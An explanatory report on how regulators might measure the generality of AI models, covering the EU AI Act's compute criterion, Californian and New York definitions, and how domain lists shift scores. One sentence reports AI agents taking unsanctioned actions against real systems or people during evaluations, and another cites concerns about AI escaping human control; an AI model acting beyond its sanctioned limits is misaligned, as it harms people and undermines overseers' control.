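# Measuring the generality of AI models: task breadth, general factors and transfer as legal thresholds

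## What a generality threshold is and who wants one

A generality threshold is a rule that sorts AI models into legal categories by how wide a range of tasks they can do. Models below the threshold, such as a program that reads chest X-rays, count as narrow, and models above it, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, count as general. Some proposals would restrict or forbid the strongest general models and leave narrow ones largely alone. Some laws already impose testing, reporting and disclosure duties on the developers of general models. Both approaches require someone to decide which models are general, which in a contested case means measuring something and choosing a cutoff, the score at which a model's legal category changes.

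*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of general-purpose AI to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers models able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Before large language models, regulators mostly dealt with systems that did one task, such as screening job applicants or scoring loan applications, and they could regulate that task.

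### How a language model becomes broad

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts step by step until the network scores well on some task. To build a task-specific model, developers collect examples of one task with the right answers, such as past loan applications and whether each borrower repaid, and train the network to reproduce those answers. For a different task, they usually start again with new data.

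Large language models are developed differently. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, identify self-supervision as their most distinctive feature. Developers hide words in ordinary text and train the model to fill them in. The hidden words serve as the answers, so nobody has to label the data or choose the tasks. The model's breadth comes from the text. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, a model has to get some chemistry right, and the same goes for a French translation or a page of computer code. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, rejects the claim that language models are narrow because they only predict words, arguing that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this single task produces a general system.

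Such a model is a foundation model, which developers train on broad data and which they or others can then adapt to many tasks. It needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system in the EU Act's sense (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). The usual way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and usually more specific dataset, such as a hospital's discharge letters. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the computation used in the original training run (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Because fine-tuning changes an existing model rather than making a new one, Wang and colleagues still treat a general model as general after it has been fine-tuned for a single prediction task.

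Researchers run benchmarks to find out what a model can do. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and the score is the share of right answers. By early 2025 the best models scored about 90 percent. Aguirre says no human could plausibly do that across all the subjects at once.

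### Generality, capability and autonomy

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a model can do. Capability is how difficult a task it can do within a domain, which is a group of tasks that an evaluator counts as one kind. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's input or oversight.

A chess engine is highly capable and may find moves that no human could predict, but it has almost no generality because it only plays chess. A small chatbot running on a phone is fairly general but not very capable. It will attempt a poem, a tax question and a few lines of code, but it does most of them badly and acts only when asked. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the state of the art, is both general and capable, and it also becomes autonomous once its developer gives it tools and lets it run. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, released general models still took few actions on their own.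 Schwab and colleagues report that by July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had recorded nineteen events, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A bidding bot in an online auction is also autonomous, since it acts without supervision, but it is neither general nor especially capable.

In words the distinctions are easy enough. In numbers, generality and capability tend to run together. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as its expected performance across an environment of tasks:

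E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks, one of them chess. An engine that scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else has an expected performance of 0.1. A weak chatbot that scores 0.1 on all ten tasks also gets 0.1, so expected performance does not distinguish the narrow program from the broad one. If the probability of chess were 0.5, the same engine would get 0.5 and the chatbot would still get 0.1. Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average hides such differences, and they add a second quantity that measures how success declines as tasks become harder. A legal line between narrow and general instead needs a measure of how success varies across kinds of task, and somebody has to decide what the kinds are and how much weight each should have.

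### Who wants a line

One motive for a generality threshold comes from the physicist Aguirre, who argues that the worst dangers of AI arise when a system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (roughly, capability). Such machines could replace people wholesale and escape human control. In Aguirre's view, systems that lack one of the three are more manageable, and many are valuable. Aguirre calls the controllable ones "Tool AI" and wants them built. Narrow systems can also be useful with relatively little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, by Aguirre's figure.

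Governments would cap the total computation behind any model's output, starting at 10^27 operations, and the rate at which models run, starting at 10^20 operations per second. Developers of systems that are below the caps but high in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if nobody could show fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by making the case that a system is weak, narrow or passive. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under existing rules.

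Under such a scheme, being classed as "narrow" is worth money, and companies will claim that status in the many doubtful cases. Aguirre treats the types of AI as points along continuous spectra and expects designs in between, such as a model that uses half its computation for general training and half for becoming superhuman in a few fields. Its makers could call it a specialist tool with some truth, though it could still do tasks outside those fields, such as writing a sonnet.

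Legislators have a different reason for setting a threshold. Schwab and colleagues argue that training determines what a model can do, that every system built on the model inherits those abilities, and that no single application shows all of them. Rules that cover only applications therefore come late, and a law that places duties on a model's developer has to define which models it covers. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, sets three conditions for a foundation model: its training data must be broad, its developer must have designed it to produce general output, and it must be adaptable to many different tasks. If training took more than 10^26 operations, the model is a frontier model and its developer has duties under the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same three conditions and the same compute threshold. According to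 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's amended RAISE Act has a matching scope, and the Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the three conditions comes with a score. The compute figure determines how nearly all models are classified. The wording about breadth would matter only if someone trained a very large model, perhaps for weather forecasting, and argued that it was narrow.

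Other jurisdictions have gone little further. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a similar concept. Just over two thirds do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many of these instead define generative AI by the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a quantitative trigger, and South Korea's definitions do not mention variety of tasks. So the EU is the only one in the sample with both a quantitative trigger and a definition that refers to breadth, and its trigger, too, is based on computation.

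### The main reason for doubt

Wang and colleagues think general models are a "poor regulatory target" because of their generality. The same model can screen job applicants, where the concern is discrimination; write children's stories, where it is age-appropriate content; draft contracts, where it is confidentiality and invented facts; and produce software, where it is security holes. A rule that applies to the model itself has to ignore these differences and can only regulate technical features such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but are weak indicators of any particular harm. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be broad in scope and shallow in substance, and would rather regulate uses and consequences.

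Their objection is strong for harms that depend on how someone chooses to use a model. An unfair hiring tool is equally unfair whether its maker built it from a foundation model or a spreadsheet of past hires. The objection is weaker when the concern is what a model would enable anyone who obtains it to do, or what it might do unsupervised, because there is then no single use to regulate. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting technical criteria as a last resort, but only if regulating uses is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms.

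Breadth is also a poor guide to some severe risks. Aguirre, who supports a generality threshold, says in a note that an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. Such a threshold would have to work alongside rules for dangerous specialities.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler, writing about compute thresholds, recommend using them as an initial filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, with safeguards chosen after closer examination. If crossing the threshold means a notification and some tests, misclassifying a model creates some paperwork for its developer. If it means strict liability or a ban, the same mistake could end a harmless product or let a dangerous one through, so the measurement has to be far more reliable.

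### Ways of measuring, and five tests for a cutoff

There are three direct ways to measure generality. The first is to list domains or benchmarks, set a standard of competence, and count how many a model passes. The second is to look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many models, and place each model on it. The third is to test transfer, which is how much training on some tasks helps with tasks of a different kind, by trying the model on a kind of task that its developers kept out of training.

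Instead of testing breadth, regulators can measure training compute, because larger training runs generally produce more capable models. Alternatively, they can ask what the developer designed the model to do, as export control officials do with goods.

Raji and colleagues doubt that any benchmark can stand for general ability. They compare the attempt to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to hold everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and a room for things one finds on a wall, and its last door, "Everything Else", opens onto the street. In their case studies, ImageNet (a collection of labelled pictures) and GLUE (a set of language tasks), they find that convenience shaped the choice of tasks more than any theory of ability did. The criticism applies to every list of domains. A legal cutoff may still work, though, because it only has to keep putting models on the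 right side of a line, not represent everything a model might do.

A generality threshold can be judged by five tests. They draw on the requirements for legal definitions in Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the features of a good regulatory metric in Heim and Koessler, and the criteria in California's statute for revising its own definitions.

1. The score tracks what the law is meant to control. Schuett divides failure here into over-inclusiveness, where a definition catches cases that need no regulation, and under-inclusiveness, where it misses cases that do. A compute figure with no condition about breadth could catch a climate model and miss a cheap misinformation bot, to take two examples from Wang and colleagues.

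2. The classification survives reasonable changes in method. If two competent evaluators choose different but defensible lists of tasks, or different weights, the same model should land on the same side. The chess engine that moved from 0.1 to 0.5 fails this test for any cutoff between those figures. Schuett's requirement of precision, that one can determine clearly whether a case falls under the definition, comes to much the same thing.

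3. The cutoff lasts. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate a series of models that starts at a tenth of a fixed limit reaches it in about twenty months. California's legislature expected its definitions to age, and told the state's Department of Technology to review them every year, beginning by January 2027.

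4. It is hard to game. Wang and colleagues recall the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and got commercially useful altered crops that fell outside the rules. A developer just above a domain-count cutoff has an easier way out, which is to train the model to fail in two or three domains and restore the skills later by fine-tuning.

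5. It is affordable. A regulator should be able to classify a model with modest effort and with information it can actually get. California's criteria favour determinations that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can make before training begins. No test of a finished model can meet the last of these.

The first and last tests conflict. Heim and Koessler concede that direct evaluations of capability are a better proxy for risk than compute, but they prefer compute for the initial filter because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it easily. Direct measures of generality face the same trade-off, and they also have difficulty with the third test because most large models are already broad. A cutoff low enough to separate these models from chess engines puts nearly all of them in one category, and a higher one has to divide models that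 differ mainly in how well they do the same wide range of tasks.

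## The rule now in force in Europe: training compute and type of output

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The European Commission, which enforces that part of the Act, identifies such models mainly by their training compute and type of output. Any direct measure of generality has to improve on this rule, which takes almost no effort to apply.

### The definition

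The definition is in Article 3(63) of the Act, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current text. It has these elements:

- The subject is an AI model, as opposed to a finished AI system with a user interface.
- The words "including where such an AI model is trained" with self-supervision at scale give a typical case. A model trained in some other way can still qualify.
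- The model "displays significant generality".
- It is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". What matters is what the model can do, even if its customers use it for only one thing.
- The way in which the developer puts it on the market makes no difference, so a free download and a paid online service count equally.
- Other companies can integrate it into a variety of systems or applications.
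- Models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping are exempt until they go on the market.

The requirements of generality and competence largely determine which models qualify, but neither has a numerical threshold. Someone applying them has to know how much generality is "significant", how well a model must do a task to do it "competently", how many tasks make a "wide range", and when two tasks are "distinct".

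Recital 98 comes closer to a test by recommending that a model be treated as general if it has at least a billion parameters (mostly the model's weights) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Recital 98 does not define "a large amount of data". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, pointed this out in its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*.

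### The Commission's criterion and its exceptions

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an "indicative criterion" because the Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text, or video from text. FLOP are the individual additions and multiplications performed during training.

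The Commission put language first because it thinks no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission concedes that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but it includes them because they can produce very varied pictures and so serve many different tasks.

A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A model can also be general-purpose without meeting the criterion, if it has significant generality and can competently do such a range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

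Most of the examples in the guidelines are models that exceed the compute threshold but are too narrow to qualify. The European Commission describes eight hypothetical kinds, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that plays chess or video games and a model that forecasts the weather fail the criterion because they produce the wrong type of output. The Commission considers that the other six meet the criterion, so only the exception excludes them. These models transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of images, compose music from written prompts, and make sound effects.

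The two image-repair models are odd cases because neither generates images from text. The reasoning fits the consultation draft better, since its criterion covered images of any kind.

The Commission's answer is conditional in all six cases. For example, the transcription model is not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, but the guidelines contain no procedure for establishing that it can do nothing else. The sound-effects example comes closest to setting a standard of competence. The model in that example can produce speech, but of such low quality that it loses consistency "over the course of a brief conversation". The guidelines give no example of a model that falls below the threshold and still counts as general-purpose.

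### The arithmetic

For large language models of the ordinary dense kind, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission accepts a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The factor is 6 because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

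Training a model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP, well under the threshold of 10^23. Reaching the threshold would take 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) tokens, or about 16.7 trillion. The last two rows below describe real models that the Commission lists but does not name.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
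| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | No |
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | No |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |

The compute threshold and Recital 98's parameter count classify the two real models in opposite ways. The model with 3.8 billion parameters is far above the recital's one billion but below the compute threshold, while the model with 600 million parameters is above the compute threshold. The compute rule can be defended, since a small model trained on a lot of text may well be more capable than a larger one trained on less. But it is not equivalent to the recital's billion-parameter test.

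Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The last figure is often a guess. For one image generator, trained for 200,000 chip-hours, the AI Office's draft assumed 56 percent and arrived at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The final guidelines assume 50 percent and give the result as 10^23, which is exactly on the line. (Without rounding it is 1.08 × 10^23, just over.)

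The European Commission allows a developer's estimate to be off by 30 percent in either direction. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.43 × 10^23, the true value could therefore be on either side of the threshold. The 600-million-parameter model is within that range.

### How the threshold moved

The consultation draft of April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The AI Office based it on four models, three of them language models trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By July the Commission had raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. It explained that several of the earlier reference models came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research, and were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The new list has eight models, and most of the language models on it were trained on 10 trillion tokens or more.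 The Commission kept the billion-parameter reference point but changed its view of how much data is "a large amount".

The threshold's legal force also changed between the draft and the final version. Under the draft, a model above the threshold was presumed to be general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final version no longer mentions presumptions, only an indicative criterion. That makes it less clear who has to prove what when a developer and the Commission disagree. The final version sets out a formal procedure for contesting a classification, but it applies to the higher tier of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP.

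In the July document, the Commission approved the content of a draft. It formally enacted the guidelines in November 2025, with the same criterion and examples, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025).

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change this definition. In the official EU text, the amendments to Article 3 concern safety components and the definitions of smaller companies, not point 63. The regulation mainly gives companies more time on high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that it neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

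One amendment now gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Whether a model counts as general-purpose can therefore determine which authority oversees the product, as well as which duties the model's developer has.

### The American definitions

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act word the breadth condition differently from the EU. The EU's condition depends on what a model can competently do, while California's depends on what the developer trained the model on and designed it for, and on whether others can adapt it. SB 53's phrase "a wide range of distinctive tasks", quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also appears in the EU's Recital 98, but SB 53 has no counterpart to "competently".

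The difference would matter in unusual cases. A model that its developer meant to be general but that performs tasks poorly could meet California's breadth condition and fail the EU's. A model built for transcription that turned out to also translate, summarise and answer questions would easily meet the EU definition, but its developer could argue in California that it never designed the model to be general.

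New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The act defines a foundation model by the same three conditions as California's law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*). It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety protocols.

The compute condition in both states is 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the Commission's figure of 10^23, so narrow models will rarely meet it. A serious speech or image tool can reach the Commission's figure, so regulators applying it regularly have to deal with narrow models.

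### What the proxy does well and badly

The practical case for the European rule is strong, and Heim and Koessler make much of the same case for compute thresholds in general. A developer can classify most models with one multiplication, using the planned sizes of the model and its data set. The European Commission derived its own reference figures partly from developers' published documentation. Because the rule doesn't use a list of tasks, nobody has to agree on one or can change the outcome by choosing a different one. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but it gives weight to the burden that anything harder to check would place on the many companies, some of them small, that must work out whether the rules apply to them.

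The consequences of an error are also moderate. Providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties can be a nuisance for a firm whose model is in fact narrow, but they do not stop it from selling the model. Fines for breaches can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since 2 August 2026.

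Compute is a poor measure of breadth, though. All eight of the Commission's examples of narrow models are above the compute threshold. The type of output rules out two of them, but classifying the other six requires a direct judgment about how many kinds of task each model can do, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

The same problem arises below the threshold, where developers can produce models with broad abilities using little computation through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the computation that directly adjusts the small model's parameters, so it leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. New York has a similar gap. Its original act covered distilled models, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports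 that the final version leaves them out. A European developer who plans a run of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP can also get below the threshold, with less effort, by training on a tenth less data. The run then finishes at 0.99 × 10^23, and the model is almost as broad. The exception for general models below the threshold would apply to both developers' models only if somebody tested what the models could do.

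In its draft guidelines, the AI Office judged benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable criteria. Yet in one example it classed a model trained only on speech as general-purpose because benchmarks showed that it could do a similar range of tasks to text models, at a similar level. The final guidelines avoid this inconsistency by adding speech to the listed outputs, and a footnote leaves open the use of benchmarks in future.

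Even with good benchmarks, officials would have to decide how to count tasks, and their examples so far do not follow one method. The Commission cites the variety of pictures an image generator can make as a reason to call it general, but it calls a music generator narrow however many styles of song it can produce. The draft guidelines also called a model trained only on computer code narrow, because they considered coding a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop that example and treat code as text, so a large coding model counts as general under the criterion unless someone shows that building a website, repairing a database and checking a program for security holes are all the same kind of task.

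## Deciding what counts as a separate domain

The number of domains an AI model covers depends on where someone draws the boundaries between them. A coding model can count as doing one task or many, depending on how its tasks are grouped. A program that translates between fifty languages covers one domain if all translation counts as a single domain, and 2,450 if each ordered pair of languages counts separately (50 × 49).

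Grading generality on a scale still requires deciding what counts as a separate domain. In 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed grading AI agents on several properties, including autonomy and generality. Their generality scale has five degrees, from agents that do one specialised task to fully general ones. The ends are easy to recognise, but to place an agent between them an evaluator has to judge how many different kinds of task it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a survey in which Zhu and colleagues sorted tests of agents first by setting (code, the web, operating systems, phones, science and games) and then by ability, such as planning or memory. An agent could count as broad under one of these groupings and narrow under the other.

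Most lists for general models divide tasks by the mental ability they require, the job in which people do them, or their subject and benchmark.

### Cognitive abilities

The best-developed list of human abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the intelligence research of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on about a century of test results and on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who can repeat long strings of digits tend to be good at repeating lists of words, so psychologists assign both tests to short-term memory.

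CHC has three levels, with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as short-term memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, which people use to find their way through a printed maze. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC to some extent.

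Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the theory to AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of an "AGI score", and left out physical ones such as touch and motor skill. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

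| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
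| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58 percent, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) repeats that figure.

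Each ability is divided into between two and ten parts, each worth points. Mathematics has five parts worth two points apiece and speed has ten worth one, while induction (finding a rule from examples) is worth four points on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators use the best tests available at the time or grade a model by hand, and a high score on an existing dataset is usually necessary for the points but not sufficient. Because companies sometimes train models on test questions or close copies, evaluators should also reword the questions. Leaving the choice of tests open helps the framework last, but it means that two careful graders can give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. A regulator whose decisions end up in court would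 need more consistent scoring.

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage because its weights stop changing when training ends, so it cannot retain what it learns from users. Developers often compensate by giving a model long records of earlier work to read. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness, and they gave GPT-5 no credit for it. That is reasonable for a definition modelled on the human mind, but a regulator might care only whether the model can continue last week's work, by whatever means.

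These scores are more than a year old. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 figures. Models have improved a great deal in the meantime. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), Khoja and Hiscott judged that models were still below human level on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that tests on-the-spot reasoning. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the newer, interactive ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. A current frontier model would almost certainly score above 57 percent on the Hendrycks framework, though nobody can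 say by how much without running the tests.

### How boundaries change the score

GPT-5's results still show how much a model's average score depends on the list of domains. Its scores out of ten are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which average 5.7.

CHC treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If an evaluator merges them and averages GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4, its total rises to 55 out of 90, or 61 percent. An evaluator can just as reasonably split mathematics into five domains, since Hendrycks and colleagues already test arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus separately. GPT-5 has full marks in all five, so its total becomes 97 out of 140, or 69 percent. If the evaluator splits speed into ten domains instead, GPT-5 gets full marks in three and zero in seven, and its total falls to 44 percent.

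| List, with equal weight for each domain | Number of domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 27% | 57% |
| Long-term memory merged | 9 | 28% | 61% |
| Mathematics split | 14 | 31% | 69% |
| Speed split | 19 | 28% | 44% |
| Every part a separate domain | 47 | 27% | 54% |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. Splitting an area into more domains gives it more weight, so GPT-5's overall score rises when evaluators split its strong areas and falls when they split its weak ones. With a cutoff of 60 percent, GPT-5 would count as narrow on three of these lists and general on the other two. GPT-4's overall score hardly changes because it scores low in almost every area.

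Splitting a domain can also change the result when a law counts passes instead of averaging scores. If a model passes a domain by getting at least half the points, GPT-5 passes five of the original ten domains. With speed split into ten, it passes eight of nineteen, which is more passes but a smaller proportion (42 percent instead of 50). The split would therefore change GPT-5 from narrow to general if the law required at least six passes, but from general to narrow if it required passes in at least half the domains.

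The domains also overlap. Following a film, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, requires hearing, vision and working memory, so one weakness can lower a model's score in several domains. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning may therefore reflect the same weakness in processing images that lowered its visual processing score.

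### Occupations and paid work

Evaluators can treat occupations as separate domains without relying on a theory of the mind. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, describes the tasks workers do in more than 900 occupations. An evaluator can give a model a sample of those tasks and count the occupations in which it does well enough. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval uses realistic work products, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects in 23 job categories.

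Anyone who fears, as Aguirre does, that machines could replace people wholesale has good reason to measure generality by the jobs a model can do. A list of jobs also avoids the argument over contortions, because a client who receives a good report does not care how the model remembered last week's instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. That is a good reason not to measure generality in dollars, but an evaluator can sort tasks by occupation without counting what the work earns.

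The number of occupations a model can do also depends on how finely they are divided. The US government's Standard Occupational Classification, which O*NET builds on, sorts the same jobs into 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations or 867 detailed ones. A model that could do only clerical work would pass one of the 23 major groups, or several dozen of the 867 detailed occupations. Many office jobs also consist largely of the same reading, drafting and spreadsheet work, so a single ability can let a model pass many of them. And because OpenAI chose mostly desk jobs for GDPval, a model could pass all 44 of its occupations without being able to do any of a plumber's work.

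### Subjects and benchmarks

Dividing by subject takes the least work because most of the tests already exist. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, sorts the nine benchmarks in its main index into knowledge work, coding, science and general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses software, mathematics, finance and law as its specific domains and covers agents and robotics separately. Artificial Analysis has no separate group for mathematics, which Stanford counts as a domain.

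Lists of this kind can make greater difficulty look like greater breadth. Three of MMLU's 57 subjects are elementary, high-school and college mathematics. A model that progresses from school to university algebra therefore gains a subject, although it has only improved in a domain it already had.

The lists also change often, because evaluators replace tests once models do too well on them. Artificial Analysis lists fourteen retired evaluations, including two in mathematics. When the company changed the tests in its index in September 2026, almost every model's score fell by around six points, according to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*. Artificial Analysis also re-scored its older models, so people could still compare them. But a statute with a fixed cutoff on that index would have reclassified most models that had scored less than about six points above the cutoff.

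### From fourteen abilities to four

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, asked outside experts how to apply the AI Act's definition by testing models. The experts' proposals do not represent the Commission's position. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, began with fourteen abilities that earlier researchers had developed from CHC and other sources. They include visual processing, navigation, planning, social interaction and metacognition (judging how far to trust one's own answers). To reduce the work for developers, Burden and colleagues kept only four:

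- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful material;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples or instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They consider these the minimum for a general-purpose model, but concede that "a different selection may be defensible". The selection favours language models because it leaves out memory, vision and hearing. The four have no exact counterparts in the Hendrycks framework, but GPT-5 would have scored 27 out of 30, or 90 percent, if that framework had counted only reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

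Burden and colleagues also separate an ability from the medium in which a model shows it. A model that reasons well in writing counts as competent at reasoning even if it cannot handle speech or pictures. On the Hendrycks list, a text-only model loses at least 28 of the 100 points: 20 for visual and auditory processing, and 8 for the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. Both choices suit their purposes, because the AI Act's test is whether a model can do a wide range of tasks, which a text-only model may well be able to do, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a model matches a person.

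Burden and colleagues observe in a footnote that "task" and "wide range" have to be defined together. They argue that the law can count either broad domains or specific types of problem and get the same result by adjusting how many it requires of a model. For example, a rule might require three domains out of four, or sixty problem types out of eighty.

The advice is sound, but adjusting the cutoff cannot always undo a change in the list of domains. Suppose two models are scored on the ten Hendrycks abilities. Model A scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 5 in everything else, for a total of 55 percent. Model B scores 0 in mathematics and 7 in everything else, for 63 percent. With a cutoff of 60 percent, only B counts as general. If legislators split mathematics into five domains, and each model keeps its mathematics score in all five, A rises to 68 percent and B falls to 45. No cutoff on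 the new list can then include B and exclude A. Legislators therefore have to decide how much mathematics should matter, and may do so without noticing when they draw up the list.

### Ways to settle the list

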